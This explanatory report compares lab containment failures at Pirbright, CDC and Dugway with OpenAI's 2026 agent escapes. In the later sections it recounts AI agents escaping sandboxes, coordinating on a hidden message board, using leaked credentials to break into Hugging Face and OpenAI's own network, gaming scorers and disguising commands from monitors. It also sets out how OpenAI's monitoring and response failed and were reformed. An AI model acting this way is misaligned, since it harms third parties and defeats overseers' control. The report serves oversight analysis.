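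On 17 September, vets on a routine patrol tested sheep and found foot-and-mouth. Some of the sheep had blisters more than ten days old, so they had almost certainly caught the disease before the all-clear. Sheep often show few signs of it, and the farm was 16 kilometres from the second infected farm, outside the area covered by the August surveillance. Anderson (2008), in *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007*, found that nobody had established how the virus reached the farm. He accepted that the all-clear followed the available scientific advice, but judged it wrong.

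| | August | September | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected premises | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Animals killed | 579 | 1,581 | 2,160 |

Defra put its own costs at £47 million and the livestock industry's at £100 million. Together these come to about £68,000 for each animal killed. The figure is so high because the bans on movement and exports affected farmers all over the country. Sheep farmers in Scotland and Wales suffered particularly from the second ban, which came when they normally bring their flocks down from the hills to sell. No one had calculated the cost to the wider economy when Anderson reported.

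### Who was responsible for the drains

The site's managers and its regulator both knew about the condition of the drains long before the outbreak. Merial wrote to Defra about it in July 2004. The environment secretary, Hilary Benn, later admitted that Merial and the institute had long disputed who should pay for repairs. Spratt found that the two had talked to Defra for several years about replacing the pipes, but that nobody had provided the money.

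When Merial asked Defra for its views on a plan to replace part of the system, an official replied that it was "outwith my competence to be able to comment on the specification" (Callaghan, 2007, *A Review of the Regulatory Framework for Handling Animal Pathogens*). Callaghan could not work out who was ultimately responsible for biosecurity across the whole site. He argued that every shared site needs a "controlling mind", a person or governing body with that responsibility.

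Defra's inspector told Anderson that he had known live virus was probably entering the drains but had trusted the final treatment plant to kill it, although the plant could only treat waste that reached it. The pipes leading to the plant were officially part of containment, yet Defra's routine inspections, usually annual, did not test any of the facilities. The inspector's concerns did not reach senior management. Anderson called the danger a "tacit risk", which people at Defra knew about and had accepted without a formal decision.

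Defra regulated the site but also had strong reasons to keep it open. By Anderson's figures, Defra supplied 43 per cent of the Pirbright laboratory's budget for 2007–08, and Spratt estimated that it funded about 65 per cent of the laboratory's work. It relied on the institute to diagnose outbreaks, an essential service it would have lost by closing the laboratory. Defra was also one of Merial's customers, and its chief veterinary officer sat on the institute's governing body, though in a personal capacity.

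The regulator also had few ways to apply pressure short of closure. Local authorities were responsible for prosecutions, the maximum fine was £5,000, and Callaghan knew of no prosecutions. Defra responded to its worries about the institute's biosecurity by issuing licences for less than the usual five years. One official inspected all ten laboratories in the highest category, among other duties. Defra spent about £100,000 a year on licensing and inspecting laboratories with animal pathogens. HSE's equivalent unit had 26 staff and cost £1.5 million, although it covered more than 400 high-containment facilities.

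Accounts differ on how much the conflict of interest contributed to the outbreak. Callaghan concluded that an independent regulator with enough expertise would at least have checked that the drains worked after receiving Merial's letter. The House of Commons Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Committee's *Sixth Report* agreed that regulatory failings seemed to have contributed. Nick Coulson of Defra told the committee that the system could be improved but had not caused the release, because the site's managers were responsible for biosecurity.

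Coulson was right about the managers' duty, and Callaghan said much the same. But a regulator exists to check whether managers are doing their duty. Defra's regulator had a written warning that they were not, but it lacked the expertise to judge the warning and the freedom to act on it. Independence alone would not have been enough. In 1978, HSE had the power to intervene at the Birmingham smallpox laboratory but had not heard about the inspectors' concerns.

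Events after the outbreak suggest that the power to stop work could have settled the argument over money. Benn made improvements to the drains a condition of Merial's new licence, and the company got permission to restart on 6 November, about three months after it had stopped. The parties had been arguing about the drains for more than three years.

### A second release, into better drains

On 19 November 2007 a faulty valve at Merial again let live virus into the shared drains, but this time the drains contained it. Live virus from the same plant had probably leaked out of the same drains in July, so the November release gives unusually direct evidence that repairing them made a difference. The comparison is rough, because the two releases may have involved very different amounts of virus.

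The accident also showed that another of the changes had not been made. Merial's licence required the two organisations to agree on how to share information, including how to coordinate what they put into the drain. They had not done so, and the institute told Anderson it had not known that Merial had restarted production. Whoever checked the site before the restart had evidently looked at the pipes more carefully than the paperwork. Defra suspended the licence the next day and reinstated it only on 25 February 2008.

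Callaghan recommended that HSE take over inspection and enforcement by April 2008, and that a single set of rules cover human and animal pathogens by the end of that year. The existing rules overlapped, and some laboratories had to meet level 3 requirements for human disease and level 4 for animal disease in the same rooms. Employers who shared a site had a legal duty to cooperate on health and safety, but they had no equivalent duty for pathogens that harmed only animals. Callaghan acknowledged that a germ's danger to animals is a poor guide to its danger to people, so he proposed letting the regulator agree exceptions case by case.

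HSE had already started routine inspections when Anderson reported in March 2008. It kept this role, and the National Audit Office (2021) found that it regulated the government's animal-disease laboratories at Weybridge, also in Surrey, as a major hazard. But regulation was only partly separated from Defra. When HSE later prosecuted the Pirbright Institute, formerly the Institute for Animal Health, it acted as Defra's agent. The charges concerned a licence that Defra had issued under the old animal-pathogen order, so the single set of rules had missed its deadline.

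The new laboratories were also slow to arrive. Anderson gave 2011 as the completion date and Spratt gave about 2012. But according to Defra, the government was still waiting for a business case for the redevelopment when it published its response to Anderson.

The Pirbright Institute pleaded guilty to breaching its licence and was fined £22,000. It said that it had reported the breaches itself and that no virus had escaped. The case is at least a sign of stricter enforcement, since Callaghan had found no earlier prosecution of any laboratory under the order. In 2014 the institute's trustees commissioned an outside review of health, safety and biosafety and accepted all of its recommendations, according to its *Pirbright external Review to ensure health, safety and biosafety regimes* (2014).

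It is harder to tell whether escapes from Pirbright have become less likely. Callaghan mentions one earlier outbreak, on a nearby farm in 1960, that people believed had come from the laboratory. Two outbreaks in roughly fifty years is about one every 25 years. At that rate, even a site that had changed nothing would have about a two-in-three chance of going a decade without another outbreak.

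## Live anthrax shipped as dead, 2014 and 2015

*Bacillus anthracis*, the bacterium that causes anthrax, can form dormant, thick-walled spores that survive conditions fatal to the growing bacterium. Dead spores keep the outer structure that detectors and diagnostic tests detect, so they are useful for developing both. Two American government laboratories tested whether their anthrax was dead, which nobody had done with the SARS virus in Beijing in 2004, but both still passed on material that they wrongly believed was safe.

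### A stuck door in Atlanta

On 5 June 2014 a scientist at a bioterrorism laboratory of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta treated anthrax with chemicals to extract its proteins. The laboratory wanted to know whether a machine that identifies bacteria by their proteins could recognise anthrax faster than the usual methods. The treatment came from another CDC laboratory, which had used it successfully on *Brucella*, a bacterium that does not form spores.

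According to CDC (2014), the scientist then spread some of the treated material on plates of nutrient jelly to see whether anything would grow. The other laboratory waited 48 hours before reading such plates, but after a telephone conversation the scientist believed that 24 hours was enough. Nothing had grown by then, so the scientist moved the rest of the material out of the level 3 laboratory and later shared it with two other laboratories.

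The scientist meant to sterilise the plates and throw them away, but the steriliser's door was hard to open, so the plates went back into the incubator. On 13 June a colleague took them out and found anthrax on one. The CDC acknowledged that nobody would have discovered the problem if the scientist had sterilised the plates as planned.

The material that left the laboratory was less dangerous than the sample on the plate because it had spent 24 hours in the chemicals instead of ten minutes. When CDC later treated 50,000 spores for 24 hours, four colonies grew. CDC concluded that staff were extremely unlikely to have come into contact with live anthrax, and nobody fell ill.

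Counts of the staff who might have been at risk vary. CDC first announced about 75, according to Infection Control Today's *CDC Lab Determines Possible Staff Exposure to Anthrax* (2014). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, later put the number at up to 70 in *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016). The chairman of a congressional hearing said over 80. CDC had trouble tracing people because some had followed colleagues through secure doors without swiping their own cards.

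A fine filter would have removed the spores. The scientist filtered half of each extract, but only to see whether filtering changed the machine's results. The anthrax that grew on the plate came from the unfiltered half. Two published papers had already called for filtering anthrax, and one had concluded that this chemical treatment did not sterilise it.

The same laboratory had made a similar mistake in 2006, when it sent live anthrax to two other laboratories in vials of supposedly safe DNA. One of them, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, tested the vials and found live anthrax. The Atlanta laboratory then introduced new checks and required a senior scientist's signature before DNA from dangerous bacteria could leave. In 2014 the scientist was preparing protein and assumed it didn't need the filtering required for DNA. After the 2006 mistake, the laboratory had fixed its procedure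 for DNA but hadn't checked which of its other procedures could fail in the same way.

### The company that checked

Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site in Utah, produced dead anthrax in bulk for military research on detection and protection. On 22 May 2015, a private company told the CDC that it had found live spores in a shipment from Dugway. The company was a commercial laboratory in Maryland, according to PBS's *Safety flaws at Army lab led to mistaken shipments of live anthrax*.

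Dugway had made 86 batches of supposedly dead anthrax since 2004 and issued a "death certificate" for each. The U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015) says that Dugway retested the 33 batches still in stock with a new CDC method and found live spores in 17. GAO counted 575 shipments of live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors in all 50 states and nine foreign countries.

Many of these laboratories had received the anthrax from other laboratories rather than directly from Dugway. By July 2015 investigators had identified 86 direct recipients, some of which had passed material on to 106 others, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's hearing record, *Continuing Concerns with the Federal Select Agent Program* (2016). Thirty-one people took preventive treatment, and nobody is known to have caught anthrax. The Defense Department took several months to find every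 recipient because laboratories did not have to keep records of where they sent dead material.

The company that found the live spores had apparently not received a certificate stating that they were dead. Christian Hassell, the Defense Department official responsible for biological defence, told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that the shipment was part of a blind test of whether companies could detect the agent. Laboratories that did receive a certificate had less reason to check. A certificate only states that a safeguard has worked, like the assurance in AI tests in 2026 that machines had no internet connection.

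### Why a dose that usually works can fail

Dugway killed spores with gamma radiation, which damages their DNA. Each increase in the dose kills roughly a fixed fraction of the spores still alive, so at the same dose a bigger batch leaves more survivors, as with Merial's waste at Pirbright. A graph of survivors against dose is called a kill curve.

Suppose a dose of radiation leaves one spore in 10 billion alive. A batch of 1 billion spores has about a 10 per cent chance of containing a survivor. If the laboratory gives the same dose to a batch of 100 billion, it should expect ten survivors. To bring the risk back down to about 10 per cent, it needs enough extra radiation to kill 99 per cent of the survivors.

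GAO cites the Defense Department's finding that its laboratories routinely irradiated more spores than their experimental data covered without raising the dose to match. Dugway used one standard dose for every pathogen because that dose had worked on anthrax before. A researcher there also described a broken motor, a turntable that did not turn and misplaced strips for measuring the dose.

All four department laboratories that produced dead anthrax worked outside the tested range, but all 17 live batches came from Dugway. The other three laboratories had 63 batches left to test, and none contained live spores. Dugway was the only laboratory producing on a large scale, and it checked the smallest share of each sample, 5 per cent, according to CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors*.

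### What a 5 per cent sample misses

Suppose ten live spores remain in a well-mixed batch and a laboratory tests 5 per cent of it. Each spore has a 95 per cent chance of being in the untested part, so the chance that all ten are there is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. The laboratory would therefore certify this batch as dead more often than not.

The table gives the chance of missing every live spore. GAO found that laboratories tested from 1 to 50 per cent of a sample.

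| Live spores in the batch | 1% tested | 5% tested | 50% tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 50% |
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 3% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% | Almost 0 |

If 5 per cent of a batch is tested, the batch would need to contain at least 59 live spores for the test to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting any. Only testing the whole batch could prove that it contained none, but that would use up all the material meant for shipping.

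These figures assume that every live spore in the sample grows before the laboratory reads the test. Healthy anthrax usually grows within two days, but damaged spores can take longer. In Atlanta, growth appeared some time between the second and eighth day, and chemicals carried over onto the plate may have slowed it. The recommended 48-hour wait might therefore not have been enough. If a laboratory reads the test too early, taking a larger sample does not help, because the live spores in it have not grown yet.

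The Washington Times (2015) reported that Dugway also left little time between irradiating the spores and testing them. Some of the live batches were up to ten years old, so the Army could not tell whether the original tests had missed live spores or some spores had repaired themselves in storage. Anthrax may be able to repair damaged DNA, but scientists do not know how much it does so after irradiation.

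### Dugway's own tests were a warning

Some batches failed Dugway's test. Staff irradiated them again until they passed, and nobody reviewed the method. According to BuzzFeed, Dugway first told investigators that spores survived irradiation 2 to 3 per cent of the time, but the investigators found the true figure was 21 per cent. *US Army Shipped Same Virulent Anthrax Strain Used After 9/11* (McGarry, 2015) cites an official who put it closer to 30 per cent.

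Even a 21 per cent failure rate should have stopped production, because the test could catch only some of the bad batches. If each bad batch contained ten live spores, a 5 per cent sample would have caught about 40 per cent of the bad batches, so about half of all batches would still have contained live spores after irradiation. Dugway used the test to sort batches, but the results were also evidence that the irradiation method did not work.

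In 2007, a research facility tested a shipment that Dugway had certified as dead and found live anthrax. The health department's inspector general found that Dugway's own test had also shown live spores and that Dugway had ignored the result. The inspector general sent a letter about the violation but did not impose a fine, reasoning that fining a federal laboratory only moves public money around. In 2006, 2007 and 2015, a recipient discovered the live anthrax.

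Investigators disagreed about how far the staff were to blame. The Defense Department's 30-day review in July 2015 found that staff appeared to have followed their protocols but that the protocols were deficient, according to Defense One's *You’re Safe-ish from Anthrax, For Now* (2015). The Army's longer investigation, which reported that December, found a "culture of complacency". Army Times' *Egregious safety failures at Army lab led to anthrax mistakes* (2016) quotes its finding that some staff "regularly manipulated data" in the records certifying that pathogens were dead.

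The Army recommended considering action against twelve people, including two former commanders, but it could not say that better conduct would have prevented the shipments. Given the kill curve and the sampling figures, staff who followed the protocol perfectly could still have certified live batches.

### Why the reforms of 2014 missed Dugway

CDC closed the Atlanta laboratory on 16 June 2014. On 11 July it stopped biological material from leaving any of its level 3 or level 4 laboratories until it had better safeguards. The White House ordered a safety stand-down at federal laboratories that summer. CDC also promised to apply the lessons to the Federal Select Agent Program, which it helps to run and which regulates work with the most dangerous pathogens across the country. But Dugway kept shipping anthrax for almost another year.

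At the 2015 hearing, a congressman asked Hassell whether the Defense Department had told its laboratories to check their own inactivation after the accident at CDC. Hassell said it had not, and that he did not know why. Each of the four laboratories that produced dead anthrax had its own method, and they reported through different chains of command. A GAO official testified that the department's senior leadership had never tracked a laboratory incident before Dugway.

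CDC had treated its accident mainly as one laboratory's failure to get a new procedure approved. Daniel Sosin, a senior CDC official, called the Dugway case "a different situation", but admitted that the regulator should have looked at anthrax inactivation more broadly. The rules made problems with inactivation easy to overlook. They exempted anthrax from regulation once a laboratory declared it dead, so live anthrax declared dead by mistake also went without oversight.

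Inspections did not catch the problem. The Army found that inspectors visited every two or three years, usually by appointment, and looked at written procedures and the state of the building. They did not review how Dugway produced dead anthrax. They could have found the problem without new laboratory work by asking to see Dugway's failed tests.

### From moratorium to rule

The Defense Department banned shipments of inactivated anthrax on 23 July 2015, and the Army extended the ban to other dangerous pathogens and toxins. In August, Army investigators found contamination outside the safety cabinets at Dugway, and CDC suspended the laboratory's registration. These measures stopped the immediate danger but did not establish a reliable way to kill spores.

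Researchers then worked on the inactivation method. *A Standard Method To Inactivate Bacillus anthracis Spores to Sterility* reports that two military institutions obtained similar kill curves for the same concentration of spores. A laboratory can use such curves to choose a dose that leaves a one-in-a-million chance of detecting a live spore. This addresses the fault more directly than taking larger samples, because the margin in the dose provides the safety and the test checks it.

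The regulator, the Select Agent Program, listed ten failures of inactivation between 2003 and 2015, but in 2016 GAO reported eleven more from the program's own database. The reporting form had no category for such failures, and the guidance did not define inactivation. Eight of the 21 failures involved anthrax. At one university, staff skipped the test to confirm inactivation because the treatment had worked "thousands of times", and did not notice that their heating block was too cool.

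Laboratories that copied a published method could also fail to inactivate a pathogen. Some relied on a chemical that researchers had reported in 2004 as effective against certain pathogens, but researchers later found that it failed to inactivate Ebola virus in 67 per cent of samples. Experts told GAO that each laboratory should reproduce a method itself before relying on it.

The two agencies that run the program, CDC and a branch of the Department of Agriculture, issued a new rule in January 2017. Inactivated material is now exempt from regulation only if the laboratory has used a procedure that test data have shown to work and has confirmed the result with a viability test. The laboratory must keep the data, sign a certificate and investigate any failure. If it cannot explain the failure, or if a recipient finds live material, it must tell the regulator.

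The duty to investigate is probably the more valuable change, because Dugway already had certificates. Under this duty, staff could not just irradiate a failed batch again and carry on. The Army had instead wanted an exemption for amounts of live material too small to infect anyone, because no test can prove that a batch contains no live spores. The exemption would be reasonable if infection were the only danger, but anthrax can multiply, and a congressman at the 2015 hearing worried that a recipient could have grown more from a live sample.

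### What the later figures can show

Failures continued after the 2014 reforms. In December 2014 CDC scientists mixed up two sets of samples and sent possibly live Ebola virus to a laboratory with less protection. In 2016 a CDC laboratory in Colorado shipped Zika, dengue and chikungunya viruses to Atlanta before confirming that they were inactivated, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Bioresearch Labs and Inactivation of Dangerous Pathogens* (2016). The sender told the recipients to wait for confirmation, and they never opened the package.

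Federal figures cannot show whether such failures became rarer after 2017. The regulator's count for earlier years was too low by at least half, so a later rise could be due to better reporting. Its totals for "releases" also include spills inside laboratories. GAO counted Dugway's 575 shipments as a single incident. Nobody knows how many times laboratories inactivated pathogens, so a failure rate cannot be calculated. Failures with pathogens outside the program may not appear at all. GAO learned of one involving tuberculosis that only the laboratory had known about.

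Enforcement was uneven too. Before Dugway, the program had required one private and two academic laboratories to write plans for correcting failed inactivation, but had not required any federal laboratory to do so. CDC and the Department of Agriculture both run laboratories of the kind they regulate, much as Defra depended on the laboratory it licensed at Pirbright. The two agencies had inspected each other's laboratories since 2012, but the Department of Agriculture did not refer either of CDC's 2014 failures for possible penalties. The Scientist's *Security Lapses in Handling of Deadly Pathogens* reports that GAO again criticised the program's lack of independence in October 2017.

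## OpenAI's agent escapes, May to September 2026

In May and June 2026 OpenAI began training several research models that it did not plan to release. For many of the training tasks, it gave the agents no internet access and no means of contacting one another. By mid-July agents had built their own message board, reached the internet through flaws in a shared internal service that supplied software packages, and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They got into Hugging Face by using credentials that people had left exposed online and flaws in the company's systems. One of the unreleased models carried out most of the intrusion. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers, took part with its usual safeguards reduced.

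### Notes in a shared service

The trouble began with tasks that no agent could complete as set. On 8 May an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open, though OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the package service, but the attempt left a file there. On 12 May another agent left a note in the service asking for someone to upload a missing protein database file that it needed. From 13 May other agents found such notes and added their own.

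OpenAI had given the agents a shared login for the package service, and they used it to leave files for one another, so none of this required a break-in. There had never really been a barrier between one agent and another, though the agents did later get past controls that were working.

By 26 May, agents had found a flaw in the service that let them reach the internet. The same day, agents in an unrelated experiment, which had limited web access, used exposed credentials to write files to Hugging Face. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the July break-in, but it was still an escape, and it happened more than six weeks earlier.

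### Warnings before the break-in

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response remained unaware of the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents probing the research network; responders traced this to a hacking evaluation and found that its agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
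| 4 and 5 July | The package service went down under the agents' activity; responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the flaws it knew about and rebuilt the service |
| 7 July | | OpenAI restarted the hacking evaluations |

The advice of 27 June is the hardest of these to explain, because the responders knew that the agents were communicating and using the package service to reach other parts of the network. They apparently did not know that agents had taken administrator control of the service the evening before. OpenAI gave no reason for the advice in its technical report. One possible reason is that a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so an alert traced to one can look like a sign that the test is working. The run continued, and the service collapsed a week later.

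The repairs of 5 and 6 July addressed only the routes that responders had found, though rebuilding the service also wiped the message board as a side effect. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, within about a day of the restart, agents reached the internet again. The CDC's anthrax laboratory had made a similarly narrow repair after its 2006 accident.

The repairs also did not change the model, which OpenAI had trained during the weeks when its agents could reach the message board and the internet. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the model and found that agents had increasingly probed the systems around them and shared data with one another. Some of this behaviour earned rewards, which made it more likely to happen again. Unlike a virus that leaks through a cracked drain, a model trained in a leaky sandbox may get better at finding leaks.

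### Inside Hugging Face

ExploitGym, the evaluation behind the break-in, has 898 tasks, each of which requires an agent to exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a flag. On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. That evening an agent with an impossible task started a new message board, and more than 50 others joined within a few hours. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board by 13 July and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Together the agents posted over 70,000 messages and files.

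On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board. Early the next morning agents extracted secret information from one of Hugging Face's servers, and that afternoon they began running their own commands there. In under 13 hours they went from one server to administrator control over several groups of servers. In all, they ran code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for the company's databases, cloud accounts and messaging system. On 13 July an agent altered a private code repository, but the change never went into use.

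Some agents recorded doubts. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but that the goal was still a solution. When another paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems, a third posted the word GO and a deadline of six minutes. But Wijk and colleagues found that over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in.

Nobody at OpenAI knew about the intrusion, so nobody there stopped it. Activity dropped after many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and the investigators could not find out why so many ended then. Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

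By then agents had turned to OpenAI's own research network. On 19 July agents running on a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator control of the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In the intervening period of about five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, broke out of their container into the machine that hosted it and created a new administrator account.

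The connection between the agents and the break-in at Hugging Face became clear on 20 July. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's package service. OpenAI announced its part in the incident the next day.

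### Why the agents did not give up

The evaluation had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the evaluation but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some were probably impossible, because the flaw that the agent had to exploit could not be exploited in practice. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and it let some agents work far longer than its public products allow. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join the board.

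Within hours of starting the board, most of the agents on it had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they obtained the flag. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the agents spent days attacking another company for no gain in score.

OpenAI and the investigators differ slightly on what the agents were looking for. In its technical report, OpenAI said they cheated by looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly looking for clues about how the scorer worked. The difference affects the remedy, because removing answers from the internet would not have stopped an agent that already had the answer. OpenAI also said the tasks lacked "a safe exit". An agent that could report a task as impossible, and get credit for being right, would have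 had less reason to cheat under either explanation.

Training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one task an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a weakness in the test set-up, copied the original into its answer and received the reward. OpenAI tries to find and correct such cases, but it runs so many training tasks that it misses some.

OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it used this mainly on internal coding tools and the training runs it thought most dangerous, not on every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI estimates that its newer monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after studying the incident and improving its monitoring with hindsight. An alert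 also might not have prevented the break-in, since responders received one on 27 June, two weeks earlier, and let the run continue.

In preliminary experiments by OpenAI, agents attempting ExploitGym tasks were less than a hundredth as likely to attack systems outside the task when they had the instructions and software that customers use. An instruction to stay within the task, unlike a classifier that blocks hacking, probably would not spoil the test, so OpenAI may not have needed to remove the instruction.

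### What the outside investigators could examine

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI chose the period they studied, 26 June to 13 July. The terms excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own network, and OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version, except a description of the scope and terms.

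METR took no payment, though the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They had the board's messages and about 1,300 very long transcripts, which were too many to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

The investigators wrote that they felt pressure because a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had influenced their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stood by their conclusions and said that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to those conclusions. The original plan was for a single two-day visit, but after the investigators criticised the data they received, OpenAI invited them back, first to answer questions about how it had selected the transcripts and then to provide a fuller set.

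The inquiry is good evidence of what the agents did, but its scope did not include why OpenAI's staff missed the warnings, and more data would not have changed that. The sighting in late May fell outside the dates it covered, and the investigators' questions about the period after 26 June concerned the agents rather than the responders. The public account of the missed warnings therefore comes mainly from OpenAI. By contrast, outside inquiries into the smallpox and foot-and-mouth escapes examined the conduct of managers and regulators as well as the route the virus took.

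The investigators also found that agents had successfully disguised one command as another in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, though always on a small scale. OpenAI wrote that no such attempt it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both findings could be correct if the monitors use a different log from the one the investigators received. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. But anyone who relies on transcripts to reconstruct an escape needs at least one record that the agents cannot alter.

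### A wiki that OpenAI had not mentioned

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described another escape from earlier in the year. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that they recovered deleted pages from the edit history of DSEwiki, a German site for software developers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and OpenAI's agents had added roughly 17,000 posts.

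According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks that agents were targeting the wiki. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the incident and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. A few days later, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that the agents had reached more sites.

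California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. He alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing (Headwaters Wire, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites*, 2026). He also accuses the company of stonewalling the state's investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

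The figure of 80 incidents is hard to interpret. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) describes them as escapes from containment, but losing control of an agent could also mean something that happened entirely inside a sandbox. The figure also can't be converted to a rate without a measure of exposure, but it does suggest that the Hugging Face break-in was the most serious of many incidents.

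### The summer pauses and the 30-minute rule

On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, and it later removed the package service from its research sandboxes. Immediately after the incident it also paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use internet tools, then decided case by case which runs could resume. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with the research model's family had stopped, but six days later OpenAI found another version of the model still in use and shut it down.

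OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described more changes. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI acted partly because of the Hugging Face incident and partly because early tests suggested that a coming model, Astra, might reach the highest level of hacking ability in its risk framework.

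The same post set out a new procedure for responding to alerts:

1. Detectors check the model's internal activity continuously and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators.
2. The system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of finding concerning activity.
3. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
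4. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

The two half-hours together allow up to an hour between detection and a pause. On 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the first alert and the first attempt to stop the runs. The change of default matters at least as much as the speed, because the new rule requires a pause whenever there is doubt, whereas on 27 June the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. OpenAI said the monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covers.

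### The escape of 20 September

OpenAI's monitors then caught a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated and fixed the error.

OpenAI had warned of this type of failure weeks earlier. It wrote in its August report that gaps often appear through human error, or through several harmless-looking changes that combine badly, so a single check of the boundary is not enough. It had also announced stronger network isolation, designed so that one compromised run could not reach the internet by itself. In September, either the new isolation had a gap or OpenAI had not yet applied it to that model's work.

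On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use them. OpenAI wrote that it should have structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models, but it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

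In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described a rebuilt, offline training environment. OpenAI had already used its strongest models to attack the new barriers. The headings for what the models found include escaping from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and communication between isolated tasks, so the tests apparently exposed real weaknesses. Finding them this way is much better than learning about them from another company.

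OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, brought these measures together. According to EconoTimes, research models now train without live internet access, and monitors cover everything the most advanced ones do. If one reaches the internet, the system automatically pauses its work and alerts security staff. A system called Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt a job. If Control Room becomes unavailable, the output of the most advanced research models also stops. Models and their safeguards must pass a safety review before employees can use them more widely, and another before public release.

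| Reform | Test by events up to November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Wider monitoring of research runs | It detected the September escape |
| Stronger isolation from the internet | A model got through in September; the rebuilt version has faced attacks by OpenAI's own models |
| 30-minute rule | A pause followed the September alert, but its start date alone does not show whether responders met the limit |
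| Pausing training | OpenAI used it in the summer and again in September |
| Automatic pause and 35-second halt | EconoTimes reports no real escape that they stopped |
| Safety cases | Events have not tested them, and OpenAI was still working towards full ones in September |

The September escape is the best evidence that the reforms helped. OpenAI's own monitors found it, whereas in July Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. But OpenAI described the September access as limited, and the agents in July had been sharing discoveries for days, so the September outcome may have been better partly because the failure was less serious.

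Control Room's 35-second halt addresses only the delay after someone gives the order, which was probably the shortest of the summer's delays. On 27 June nobody gave the order, and on 19 July it took more than five hours to come. The automatic pause removes that wait if a model reaches the internet. But the 27 June alert was about agents probing OpenAI's internal network, and for a warning like that, the 30-minute rule still depends on the people who receive it.

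## AI evaluations left connected to the internet, 2026

Unlike OpenAI's models, Anthropic's could reach the internet without getting past any working controls. In seven evaluation runs, the earliest in January 2026, four Claude models broke into systems belonging to third parties.

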